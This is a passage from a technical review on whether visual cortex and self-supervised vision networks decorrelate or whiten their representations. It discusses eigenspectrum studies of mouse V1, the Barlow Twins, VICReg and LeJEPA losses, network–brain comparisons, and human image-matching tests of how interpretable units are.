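A population's eigenspectrum shows how far it is from being white, which its sparseness doesn't show. The eigenspectrum is the list of variances of the activity's principal components, from largest to smallest. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) measured it by recording about 10,000 neurons at a time in V1 of awake mice that saw about 2,800 photographs twice each. To remove random noise, they counted only variation that recurred when the mouse saw the same image again.

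In a white code, every component has the same variance, so the eigenspectrum is flat. In the mice, the variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first. Photographs also have a steep spectrum, but the 1/n pattern in V1 persisted when Stringer and colleagues whitened the photographs before showing them, so the photographs' spectrum alone does not explain it.

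A population can be far from white even if most pairs of its neurons are weakly correlated. If 10,000 neurons have equal variances and a 1/n spectrum, the root-mean-square correlation between pairs is about 0.13, but the ten directions with the most variance hold 30% of the total. Weak correlations add up when thousands of neurons share them, so recordings from pairs, like Vinje and Gallant's, can show that correlations fall but not that the code is close to white.

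### Why a flatter spectrum would be unsmooth

Stringer and colleagues see the 1/n spectrum as a compromise between uncorrelated responses, which carry the most information, and a smooth code, in which similar images produce similar activity. They proved that a code can't be smooth if its spectrum falls too slowly.

Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, use a simple example that shows why. Suppose that neurons encode only the angle θ of a line, and that the components of their activity are waves of increasing frequency n:

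n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ

The variance of these components falls as 1/n^α, so α is the steepness of the spectrum and α = 0 is a white code. If the line turns slightly, a wave of frequency n changes n times as fast as a wave of frequency 1 with the same amplitude. Squaring the rates of change and adding them up gives the sensitivity of the whole code:

K = Σ n^(2−α)

With α = 4, K never exceeds 1.64, however many frequencies the code includes. With α = 0, K is about 338,000 for 100 frequencies and about 334 million for 1,000, so as the population grows, even a tiny turn of the line produces a completely different pattern. K stays finite as frequencies are added only if α is greater than 3.

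For a stimulus with D independent dimensions instead of one, the critical value is

α = 1 + 2/D

Natural images vary in many ways, so D is very large and the critical value is close to 1. The mouse spectrum therefore seemed as flat as it could be without losing smoothness.

Tatsukawa and Teramae doubt that losing smoothness would do much harm. They calculated the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an ideal observer could work out the stimulus from the neurons. If σ₁ is the strength of the noise in the stimulus and σ₀ the strength of the noise in each neuron, it is

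I = K / (σ₀² + σ₁²K)

As K grows, I approaches a maximum of 1/σ₁². If the two kinds of noise are equally strong, I is half of this maximum when K is 1 and 99% of it when K is 99. An unsmooth code loses nothing because it still contains slow waves, which an observer can rely on. In simulations, removing the neurons with the fastest waves hardly affected the estimates, while removing those with the slowest waves quickly made the estimates worse.

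On this account, a flatter spectrum is wasteful rather than fragile, because it uses more activity without adding information. When Tatsukawa and Teramae subtracted a small penalty for activity, the best exponent was exactly the critical one. A large enough penalty would favour a steeper spectrum.

### What later analyses found

Pospisil and Pillow dispute how Stringer and colleagues measured the spectrum. The method finds the directions in which signal and noise together vary most, then measures the signal along them. Strong noise can turn the first direction away from the one where the signal is largest. In simulations matched to the mouse recordings, this made the spectrum look flatter than it was.

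Pospisil and Pillow used a new estimator and found that the spectrum bends in all seven of the original recordings. The exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 after that, neither of which is close to 1. The table compares their result with a 1/n spectrum and a white code for about 10,000 neurons.

| Spectrum | Variance of the 10th component, relative to the 1st | Share of variance in the first ten | Components needed for 75% of the variance |
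| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 1 | 0.1% | 7,500 |
| 1/n | 0.1 | 30% | about 900 |
| Pospisil and Pillow's fit | about 0.3 | 30% | about 360 |

The variances of the first ten components are more equal than in a 1/n spectrum, but the rest fall faster, and the code as a whole is even further from white. A final exponent of 1.2 means that the spectrum is steeper than smoothness requires, which weakens the explanation that V1 sits exactly at the smoothness limit. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise could explain the shape without smoothness, as in Atick and Redlich's theory of the retina. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* found their estimator generally robust, but less stable when its starting guesses were far from the true values.

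The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), adds that models of V1 predicted the leading components more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons. In the 2024 analysis, the first ten components also had, on average, 7.7 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the average neuron. Many neurons share these features, and pooling the neurons averages out the noise. Researchers looking for something legible in mouse V1 may do better with a direction across many neurons than with a single neuron, and the redundancy between neurons makes such a direction reliable.

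Data from other species also suggest that visual cortex does not whiten its responses. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1, but from only 166 neurons and with the estimator that Pospisil and Pillow criticize. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed fMRI recordings from people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs. The variance fell steadily across almost four orders of magnitude in component rank, with an exponent of about 1.6. They warn against comparing this exponent with the mouse results, because it depends on the estimator. Voxel data also can't show how correlated the neurons within each voxel are.

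Gauthaman and colleagues found similar spectra in V1, V2, V3 and V4, flattening slightly from V1 to V4. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) instead emphasizes differences between human visual areas, perhaps partly because its exponents come from a much narrower range, roughly components 10 to 100. Neither study found that the cortex gradually turns its input into a white code.

### When the most variable features deserve the most resources

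Whitening scales down the features that vary most until their variance matches the rest. Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) argue in *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* that efficient coding can require the opposite, depending on where noise enters.

If most of the noise enters after a signal has been amplified, as it might in the optic nerve, amplifying a weak signal lifts it above the noise. With a limit on total output, the best code is then white, meaning that its outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. But amplification can't remove noise that is already in the signal, as with fine detail in the retina. Suppose one feature has a variance of 9, another has a variance of 0.25, and each arrives with noise of variance 1. Equalizing the outputs would give half of the total output to the second feature, and 80% of that half would be noise. A better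 code would give more of the output to the first feature, which is 90% signal.

Hermundstad and colleagues think the cortex is often in this position because it has to estimate complex features from small samples. For example, a patch of texture with 100 pairs of neighbouring black or white pixels gives an estimate of the correlation between neighbours with an error of about 0.1. That estimate is useful if the true correlation varies between scenes by 0.3, but if it varies by only 0.02, an observer would do better to assume the average value.

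To test this, they cut 724 photographs into patches, removed the average pairwise correlations, and turned every pixel black or white. They then measured nine statistics of the patterns in a two-by-two-pixel window. Correlations between horizontal or vertical neighbours varied most from patch to patch, followed by those between diagonal neighbours, then a statistic of all four pixels, and finally the statistics of three pixels.

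Four people then saw artificial textures, each containing a chosen amount of only one or two of these statistics. Each image appeared for 120 milliseconds, and the person had to say whether a textured patch was at the top, bottom, left or right. People were most sensitive to the statistics that varied most in the photographs, and the order of sensitivity was the same for all four. After a single rescaling, sensitivity and variability agreed at 0.987 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* extended the result to textures with shades of grey, and *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding* extended it to rats.

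The predictions are impressively accurate, but none of these perceptual tests measured cortical activity. Hermundstad and colleagues infer that the limits arise in the cortex because people had to combine information from 100 to 200 pixels, a wider area than retinal cells are likely to cover, and because groups of cells in the cat's retina did not respond to the four-pixel statistic. The result is also compatible with another kind of redundancy reduction. People are barely sensitive to some patterns outside the two-by-two window that vary a lot but are predictable from simpler ones, so the visual system seems to neglect what it can already infer, without equalizing what remains.

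### What the cortex economizes on

In *The spatial structure of correlations in natural scenes shapes neural coding*, Rikhye and Sur (2014) looked for whitening directly by changing the correlations in a film while leaving its edges in place. They recorded close to 100 neurons at a time in mouse V1. The neurons' responses were more correlated and more reliable when the film was more correlated. The correlations between neurons also fell with distance much as those in the film did. Rikhye and Sur conclude that V1 preserves correlations that the retina removes, though the marmoset and mouse recordings described earlier suggest that the retina also leaves many of them in place. The result comes from a short conference abstract, but it fits the steep spectra better than it fits whitening.

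The most plausible pressure on the cortex is a limit on total activity, combined with noise that makes some features not worth encoding. This would produce moderately sparse activity and an uneven spectrum, and it could favour competition between neurons that would otherwise encode the same thing. It would not push every correlation to zero or keep as few neurons active as possible, so premise 1 holds only weakly for the cortex. Penalizing total activity during training would imitate the cortex better than whitening every layer, because whitening would also equalize the differences in variance that the cortex appears to keep.

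## Networks trained to decorrelate, compared with brains

Premise 2 is that networks under the same pressure as the brain learn features like the brain's. The direct way to test it is to train networks that differ only in that pressure and compare them with brain recordings. Many of the networks in such comparisons learn from unlabelled photographs. The training program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both versions the same output. A network could achieve this by giving the same output for every photograph, a useless result called collapse. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) describes decorrelation as one of several ways to prevent collapse.

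### The Barlow Twins loss

Let C_ij be the correlation, across a batch of photographs, between output unit i for the first version of each photograph and output unit j for the second version. The loss in *Barlow Twins* is

L = Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²

The first term is zero when every unit responds the same way to both versions. The second is zero when different units are uncorrelated, and λ, which worked best at 0.005, sets its weight. Even with this small weight, the second term can be large, because with 8,192 output units it adds up about 67 million numbers, while the first adds up 8,192. If all the units carried the same signal, the first term would be zero and the second, after weighting, would be about 335,000.

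*Barlow Twins* also reports results with each of the two terms removed. Each network trained for 300 passes through ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A simple classifier trained on the network's representations was then right 71.4% of the time with both terms, 57.3% without decorrelation, and 0.1% with decorrelation alone, which is no better than guessing. Units can therefore be decorrelated without representing anything useful. The network learns about the photographs because it is rewarded for ignoring the alterations.

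Longer training raised the full method to 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for a network trained with labels. SimCLR, a contrastive method that pushes the outputs for different photographs apart, reached 69.3%. BYOL, which has no decorrelation term and avoids collapse by treating its two copies of the network differently, reached 74.3%. So decorrelation works well, but it isn't necessary for learning good representations.

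### Decorrelating a layer that researchers discard

The loss acts only indirectly on the representation that researchers later use. In *Barlow Twins*, the main network produces a 2,048-unit representation, which a smaller network, the projector, turns into the 8,192 outputs that enter the loss. Uelwer and colleagues explain that researchers discard the projector after training.

This matters because the projector can do the decorrelating itself. If a representation y has an invertible covariance matrix Σ, a projector that computes

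z = Σ^(−1/2) y

gives white outputs however correlated the units of y are. Real projectors are nonlinear, which gives them more freedom still. In fact, 8,192 uncorrelated outputs can't all be linear mixtures of 2,048 units, so a projector that fully met the target would have to create much of the decorrelation in its own nonlinear steps. When researchers compare the main network with a brain, they are therefore testing an indirect effect of decorrelation pressure, and the layer they compare may not be decorrelated at all.

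VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization, has three terms in its loss. One brings the outputs for the two versions of a photograph together, one keeps the variance of each unit from falling too low, and one pushes the covariances between units towards zero. The variance term is essential because a constant unit has zero covariance with every other unit, so a collapsed network would satisfy the covariance term perfectly. Uelwer and colleagues note that VICReg calculates covariances within each version, whereas Barlow Twins calculates correlations across the two. The difference seems minor, since *Barlow Twins* reports similar performance in preliminary tests that calculated the correlations within a single version.

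### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) sets a stricter target than the Barlow Twins and VICReg papers, which LeCun also co-wrote. The method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from that of another. It trains the outputs to follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in every direction. Such outputs are white and statistically independent.

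Their argument is that a designer who doesn't know what people will later use a network for should prepare for the worst case. A small example (with invented numbers) shows why equal variances help. Suppose a regression with a penalty on large weights has to recover a signal that one component of the representation carries. If the component has variance v and the penalty has strength a, the regression recovers the signal at

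v / (v + a)

of its true size. With a = 0.1 and two components of variance 1, the figure is 91% whichever component carries the signal. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1 instead, it is 95% for the strong component and 50% for the weak one. The white representation has the better worst case, though the uneven one is better if the signal happens to lie in its strong component.

LeJEPA enforces the target with a training term called SIGReg. At each step, it picks random directions and finds where a batch of N outputs falls along each one. It then compares these positions with a standard Gaussian by calculating

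T = N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where φ(t) is the average of e^(itx) over the positions x, and w(t) is a weighting function. For a standard Gaussian, φ(t) would be e^(−t²/2), so T measures the mismatch. A distribution that is a standard Gaussian along every direction is an isotropic Gaussian as a whole. Balestriero and LeCun show that checking only the mean and standard deviation along each direction would give VICReg, in the limit of many directions. With SIGReg, a large vision transformer reached 79% on ImageNet.

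They illustrate what VICReg misses with two units whose joint values form an X, because the second unit always equals the first or its negative. The units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but they are not independent. SIGReg detects this dependence and spreads the X into a round cloud. That is a loss for legibility, because the X is a perfectly sparse code on different axes. If x₁ and x₂ are the two units, exactly one of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 is active at a time. Sparse coding and ICA could find those axes in the X, but a round Gaussian cloud has no preferred axes to find.

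### What has followed LeJEPA

Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that even LeJEPA doesn't produce its target distribution. They made batches of 256 artificial outputs, each with 64 units, but confined them to fewer dimensions and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. The underlying statistical test accepted every batch with 48 dimensions and 90% of those with only 32. Larger batches made the test more discriminating, but testing more directions did not. In trained LeJEPA networks, too, the outputs occupied far fewer dimensions than there were units.

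Das and Chaudhari also argue that the target itself is wrong. If ρᵢ is the length of the output vector for image i, and Dᵢ measures how much the directions for its different views disagree, the term that brings views together is proportional to

Σ ρᵢ² Dᵢ

Suppose the available lengths are 1 and 2, and the disagreement is 0.1 for a clear image and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. Giving the ambiguous image the shorter vector results in a total loss of 0.9, while the reverse results in 2.1. Training therefore tends to link an output's length to its direction, but in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent.

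Their replacement for SIGReg, PolarReg, sets targets for the lengths of image representations and the angles between them, but allows lengths and angles to depend on each other. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. An early version of PolarReg reached 80.0% when it also required lengths and angles to be independent, and 81.0% when it did not. On full ImageNet, PolarReg matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and finished 1.8 percentage points higher.

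Other successors change the target. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026), which handles several kinds of data together, uses a correlated Gaussian because they all share some content. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) targets sparse, non-negative outputs. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies Gaussian pressure within subspaces to networks that predict how a scene will change. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) train similar networks without prescribing any distribution. They instead require that each action be identifiable from the change it causes in the representation, which is impossible if the network has collapsed.

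| Method | What prevents collapse | Would rotated units meet the target equally well? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barlow Twins | uncorrelated units | yes |
| VICReg | uncorrelated units with enough variance | yes, if their variances are equal |
| LeJEPA | an isotropic Gaussian | yes |
| PolarReg | set distributions of lengths and angles | yes |
| Rectified LpJEPA | sparse, non-negative units | no |

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) cites a proof that matching a network's representations of different views of the same input, with a Gaussian target for their distribution, recovers the hidden variables behind the data up to a linear map. Like Zhou and Klindt's result for networks trained with labels, the proof does not determine how that map mixes the variables. Of the methods in the table, only Rectified LpJEPA has a target that favours particular axes.

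### Changing the objective and nothing else

Large comparisons of existing networks have not identified decorrelation as an advantage. Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, found that architecture had little effect on how well networks predicted human brain activity. The training task had a clear effect, but the better predictors included both networks trained to categorize images and networks trained without labels. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), a larger 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues found that very different architectures could match the brain about equally well, and that the variety of the training images had the most consistent influence. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* instead summarizes earlier work as showing that training data and objective both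 often matter more than architecture.

Yerxa, Feather and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT*. They trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with three losses: SimCLR, Barlow Twins, and MMCR, which lies between the other two. They used penalized regression to predict four sets of recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex.

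Yerxa and colleagues improved the predictions with a further term that could be added to any of the losses. Ordinary training of this kind trains a network to give the same output however the program alters a photograph, but neurons in inferior temporal cortex retain a good deal of information about an object's pose and the viewing conditions. The researchers therefore applied the same two alterations to two different photographs. The added term rewarded the network if its output changed in the same way for both photographs, and in a different way for other alterations. The Barlow Twins version applied its loss to the changes in output as well as to the outputs.

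The added term improved the match with the brain over a fairly wide range of strengths. The best network used Barlow Twins and ranked tenth of about 250 on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, when Yerxa and colleagues tested it. That rank depended on the added term, so it can't be credited to decorrelation alone. Yerxa and colleagues also cite earlier findings that networks trained without labels predict neurons' responses about as well as networks trained with labels.

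None of these studies shows that decorrelating objectives beat contrastive or supervised ones by a consistent margin. Regression is a weak test of whether decorrelation makes units brainlike, because its results don't depend on which axes the units define.

### Face units and scene units

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used a stricter comparison in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024). Human visual cortex has areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Prince and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet with the Barlow Twins loss to see whether similar units would develop without training on these categories. To find selective units, they used the same images and much the same statistics that researchers use to find these areas in a person's brain.

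In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. Only the trained units kept their preferences on a new set of 400 images.

Prince and colleagues then silenced each group of units and measured how often the correct ImageNet category, out of 1,000, was still among a classifier's top five guesses. Silencing the face units lowered accuracy on the ten most affected categories by 53 percentage points, while silencing the scene units barely changed accuracy on those ten. Several of the ten were dog breeds, and others, such as seat belts, often appear in photographs with people. Silencing randomly chosen units did not produce this pattern, so the selective groups seem to have separate functions.

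The word units show that labels can mislead, because silencing them harmed the recognition of insects as well as padlocks and wallets. Prince and colleagues suggest that this may simply be because ImageNet contains little writing, but they also mention a report that a word area in the human brain responds more to insects than to chairs or cars.

To compare the network with the brain, the researchers predicted each face-selective voxel's response from the face units alone, and did the same for the other categories. They also required most weights to be zero and none to be negative. With negative weights, a scene unit could predict a face voxel just because the two often respond in opposite ways. Keeping most weights at zero limits how much the regression can mix units. The table gives the average correlations for eight people viewing 515 photographs that were not used to fit the weights.

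| Brain area and what it prefers | Correlation with the area's response | RSA score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fusiform face area 1, faces | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Parahippocampal place area, scenes | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Extrastriate body area, bodies | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Visual word form area 1, words | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The units whose preference matched an area's nearly always predicted that area best. With ordinary regression, every group of units predicted every type of area reasonably well, so this correspondence would not have been visible without the constraints. A network trained only to recognize faces scored 0.32 for the face area, compared with 0.58 for the face units of the general network.

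This is much better evidence for brainlike units than a high regression score, but it isn't evidence for decorrelation in particular. Prince and colleagues got similar results from one AlexNet trained with a different contrastive objective and another trained with labels. They attribute this to all three objectives forcing a network to tell many varied images apart. They count Barlow Twins as contrastive in effect, although it contrasts units rather than images.

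### Whether more dimensions help

Decorrelation could still help indirectly by spreading a representation over more dimensions. A common measure of this is the participation ratio,

D = (Σ v_k)² / Σ v_k²

where v_k is the variance of the kth principal component. A white code with 10,000 units has D = 10,000. If the variances instead fall as 1/n, the pattern that Stringer and colleagues reported for mouse V1, D is only about 58.

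Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found a strong tendency for networks with higher-dimensional representations to better predict the responses of monkey neurons and human voxels to new images. These networks were also better at learning new categories. Many researchers had expected good models of the visual system to compress images into few dimensions, which might help them ignore irrelevant changes.

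Flattening a network's spectrum does not necessarily make the network more brainlike. Rescaling every component of a layer to the same variance raises D to its maximum but leaves the score under plain regression unchanged. For the score to rise, the dimensions have to contain something that the brain also represents, or the spectrum has to help a penalized regression find that shared information with limited data.

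Canatar and colleagues (2023) attribute a network's fit to both its spectrum and its alignment, meaning how much of the brain's response lies along each of the network's components. The earlier example with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 shows why neither factor is enough alone. That representation has a D of 1.1, compared with 2 for the white one, yet it recovers more of a neuron's signal than the white one if the neuron follows the strong component, and much less if the neuron follows the weak one. On this view, high dimensionality could correlate with better predictions across a large collection of networks without causing them.

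In a later study, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions that recur in networks with different architectures, tasks and training images. The recurring dimensions also best matched human fMRI recordings. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

The two results are compatible if they reflect different aspects of the match between network and brain. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a similarity score depends mostly on a network's strong dimensions, so it can stay high when the network loses many weak ones. The weak dimensions can still help predict voxels' responses to new images. A network may therefore need many dimensions to predict fine differences in the brain's responses but only a few to reproduce their general structure. Whitening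 also gives the dimensions equal variance, which neither result requires.

### Making neighbours more alike

Other work makes networks more like the brain by adding correlations. Nearby neurons in visual cortex often respond to similar things, which is why face-selective neurons form areas large enough for a scanner to detect. The Barlow Twins network had face units but no equivalent of a face area, because its training did nothing to place units with similar responses near each other.

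Margalit and colleagues (2024) trained topographic networks, in which every unit has a position on a simulated sheet of cortex. An extra training term makes the responses of neighbouring units more correlated, and the networks develop maps like those in the brain. Regression and RSA scores don't depend on the units' positions, so having brain-like maps is another way a network can be humanlike.

Local correlation doesn't require a highly correlated code overall. For example, if a layer has 1,000 units in 100 patches, and the ten units in each patch respond identically while different patches are uncorrelated, more than 99% of pairs of units are uncorrelated, but D is 100 instead of 1,000. A decorrelation penalty on this layer would raise D by making the ten units in each patch respond differently, which would also destroy the map and make the arrangement less like the cortex. Decorrelation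 and topography conflict only if they act on the same layer, so a projector might spare the map because the penalty would then act on a different set of units.

### Sparse units from noise

Some brainlike properties that researchers associate with sparsity pressure may emerge without a training term dedicated to sparsity. For example, Bricken's noise-removing networks developed sparse activity and edge filters without one. His explanation depends on the ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

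Suppose noise shifts a unit's input randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. A unit whose input would otherwise be −0.5 turns on by mistake 31% of the time, but one at −3 does so only about once in 700. A unit well above zero almost never turns off by mistake, but it passes on all the noise it receives. Training therefore favours units that are usually far below zero and jump well above it when their output is useful. When two units with similar incoming weights are on together, their errors are correlated and can add up, so training also favours units with different filters. In this setting, noise produces both activation sparsity and some pressure towards decorrelation.

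The effect appeared with two kinds of random noise, several image datasets, and other activation functions that are nearly flat on one side, but not with the symmetric sigmoid and tanh. The networks stayed sparse after Bricken gradually removed the noise. On a classification task, a network trained with moderate noise had 45% of its units active, compared with 66% without noise. Its accuracy was also slightly higher (94.3% versus 93.4%). However, that network was given features already extracted by another network, whereas the edge filters came from networks that worked directly on pixels. Bricken also reports that noise lowered accuracy in AlexNet, but not in the deeper perceptrons and transformers he tried.

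His claim that the filters are biological is modest. He finds it striking that they emerge at all from noise alone, but he doesn't claim that they match real receptive fields especially closely.

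## Whether people recognize the resulting features

Premise 3 is that a person who looks at what activates a unit should be able to tell what it responds to. The face and scene units that Prince and colleagues found seem to satisfy this premise, but the researchers had chosen those categories in advance, and most units in a network fit no such category. The image-matching test mentioned earlier works for any unit, even if no one has a name for what it responds to.

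### The image-matching task

The usual version of this test goes back to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020), which evaluated feature visualization, a popular tool that adjusts an artificial image until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. People guided by these synthetic images could tell which of two new photographs activated a unit more strongly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate and more confident when guided by ordinary photographs that activated the unit.

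*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the task to 767 units from nine image networks. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new photographs should activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

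The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. People guided by photographs scored around 80% for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to recognize, and people did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Units were also no easier to recognize in networks that behaved more like humans, as measured by how closely their classifications agreed with people's.

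The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when synthetic images were the guide.

Zimmermann and colleagues expected that rarely active units might respond to something more specific and so be easier to recognize, but they found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit was active and how easily people recognized what it responded to. The networks had not been trained to be sparse, so this result doesn't show whether training for sparsity would make units easier to recognize.

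Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, examined how training affects legibility. They scored units automatically, using CLIP, a network that relates images to text, to compare the images that activate each unit. Adding a sparsity penalty during training improved the scores overall. Dropout, which silences random units during training, made units clearer but also more redundant. If that is right, redundancy and legibility can rise together, which casts some doubt on the idea that removing redundancy produces legibility.

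### A flaw in the task

A participant can sometimes answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If several of the weakly activating images show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other photograph is the better choice.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50% by guessing. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. With the original images, people had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. Small differences between networks on this task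 therefore mean little unless someone has measured each network's baseline.

### A network built from principal components

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) used a related task to test efficient coding directly. Its 11-layer network learns without labels or backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting all layers at once by passing error signals back from the output.

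Each layer first applies nine fixed filters to every channel it receives: eight that pick out edges at different angles and one that blurs. This multiplies the number of channels by nine. The layer then compresses the longer list by principal component analysis (PCA). Let a be the list of filter responses to an image, averaged over all positions, and Σ the covariance matrix of a across images. The layer's kth channel is

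y_k = v_k · a

where v_k is the eigenvector of Σ with the kth largest eigenvalue, λ_k. For any two channels j and k, it follows that

cov(y_j, y_k) = v_jᵀ Σ v_k = 0

while the variance of channel k is λ_k. The channels are uncorrelated but their variances are unequal, so they are not white.

The layers learn in order, each from the output of the one before. The last layer receives 512 channels, expands them to 4,608 and keeps 256. Training used only 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. The early layers came to respond to edges and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

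Passi and colleagues preferred PCA to whitening partly because Hermundstad and colleagues had argued that the cortex should give more resources to features that vary more. They also liked that PCA has a single best solution, whereas ICA's result depends on the starting point and the algorithm.

For the behavioural test, the researchers used the 50 channels with the highest variance in the last layer. They ran a million images through the network and, for each channel, took the 48 that activated it most and the 48 that activated it least. They split each set of 48 into two groups of 24. In each trial, a participant saw one group as the target and chose which of two other groups matched it. The correct choice was the other half of the same set, and the incorrect one came from the opposite end of the channel. Each channel appeared twice, once with each end as the target, for 100 trials in total.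 Four further trials had an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed one.

They ran the experiment on four networks with the same architecture, each with its own group of participants.

| How the network learned | People recruited | People analysed | Correct choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA in every layer, 10,000 unlabelled images | 45 | 35 | 87% |
| No training | 46 | 35 | 68% |
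| Labels, one million images | 48 | 38 | 96% |
| PCA in the last layer only | 44 | 33 | 60% |

In the network with PCA in every layer, people also responded faster to channels with higher variance. The rank correlation between a channel's variance rank and its average reaction time was 0.37, which is moderate but in the direction that Hermundstad and colleagues' version of efficient coding predicts.

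### What the 87% depends on

These results are impressive for a network trained on 10,000 images without labels, but decorrelation alone can't explain them. The network with PCA in only the last layer has outputs that are decorrelated in the same sense, and it scored lowest of the four. Repeating the procedure through the whole hierarchy made the difference, because it gave the last layer useful features to combine.

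Surprisingly, the last-layer-only network did even worse than the untrained one, possibly because the task scores each channel separately and doesn't penalize repetition. Suppose the strongest variation in an untrained network is between light and dark photographs. Random mixing puts some of that variation into most channels, and people can match all of those channels by brightness. PCA puts it into one channel, so the other 49 have to vary in other ways, which people may not notice in a network with random layers. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, decorrelation made the average channel harder to recognize.

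The experiment is also weak evidence about whitening. The unequal variances are not preserved through the network, because each layer rescales its filter responses to equal variance before applying PCA. The rescaled responses are still correlated, so they are not white. The last layer could be whitened by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation. That would hardly change which images activate a channel most, so people would probably score about the same, although a top 50 could no longer be chosen by variance. Rotating the whitened channels would give an equally white code with completely different images for each channel. Passi and colleagues did not try a rotation, which would have been the most direct test of whether the principal axes are special. They also did not compare their network with an ICA or sparse one, and they leave ICA and non-negative sparse methods to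 future work.

The 87% figure may overstate how well people recognize the features. Participants saw only 50 of the 256 channels, and their slower responses to lower-variance channels suggest that the other 206 would be harder. They could also have used elimination. If the images at one end of a channel all show water and those at the other end have nothing in common, participants can get both trials right just by looking for water. The comparison with the supervised network is hard to interpret because that network had both labels and 100 times as many images.

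### The same network and the brain

Passi and colleagues also used penalized regression to predict fMRI responses in the high-level ventral stream of eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. They compared an untrained network, one trained with PCA, one trained with labels, and a hybrid that started from the PCA weights and then learned from labels.

With only 1,000 training images, one from each ImageNet category, PCA alone predicted the brain much better than an untrained network did. The hybrid improved on PCA from the sixth layer onwards and clearly beat the network trained on labels alone. With 10,000 images, PCA still beat the untrained network by a wide margin, but the hybrid and the label-trained network performed about equally well.

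PCA gave the network a good starting point when labelled images were scarce, but the advantage disappeared with ten times as many images. The pattern was similar for classification. The hybrid learned categories faster from few examples, and it lost little accuracy when the researchers froze its first five layers as PCA had left them. Shuffling the numbers within each eigenvector eliminated the faster learning, so the benefit came from the directions PCA had found rather than from the general size of the weights.

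### Non-negative units

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fixes a network's axes differently from PCA, by preventing units from taking negative values. Ordinary contrastive methods compare two images x and x′ only through the dot product of their representations, f(x) · f(x′). Rotating the representations doesn't change this product, so these methods leave the axes free, as decorrelation penalties do.

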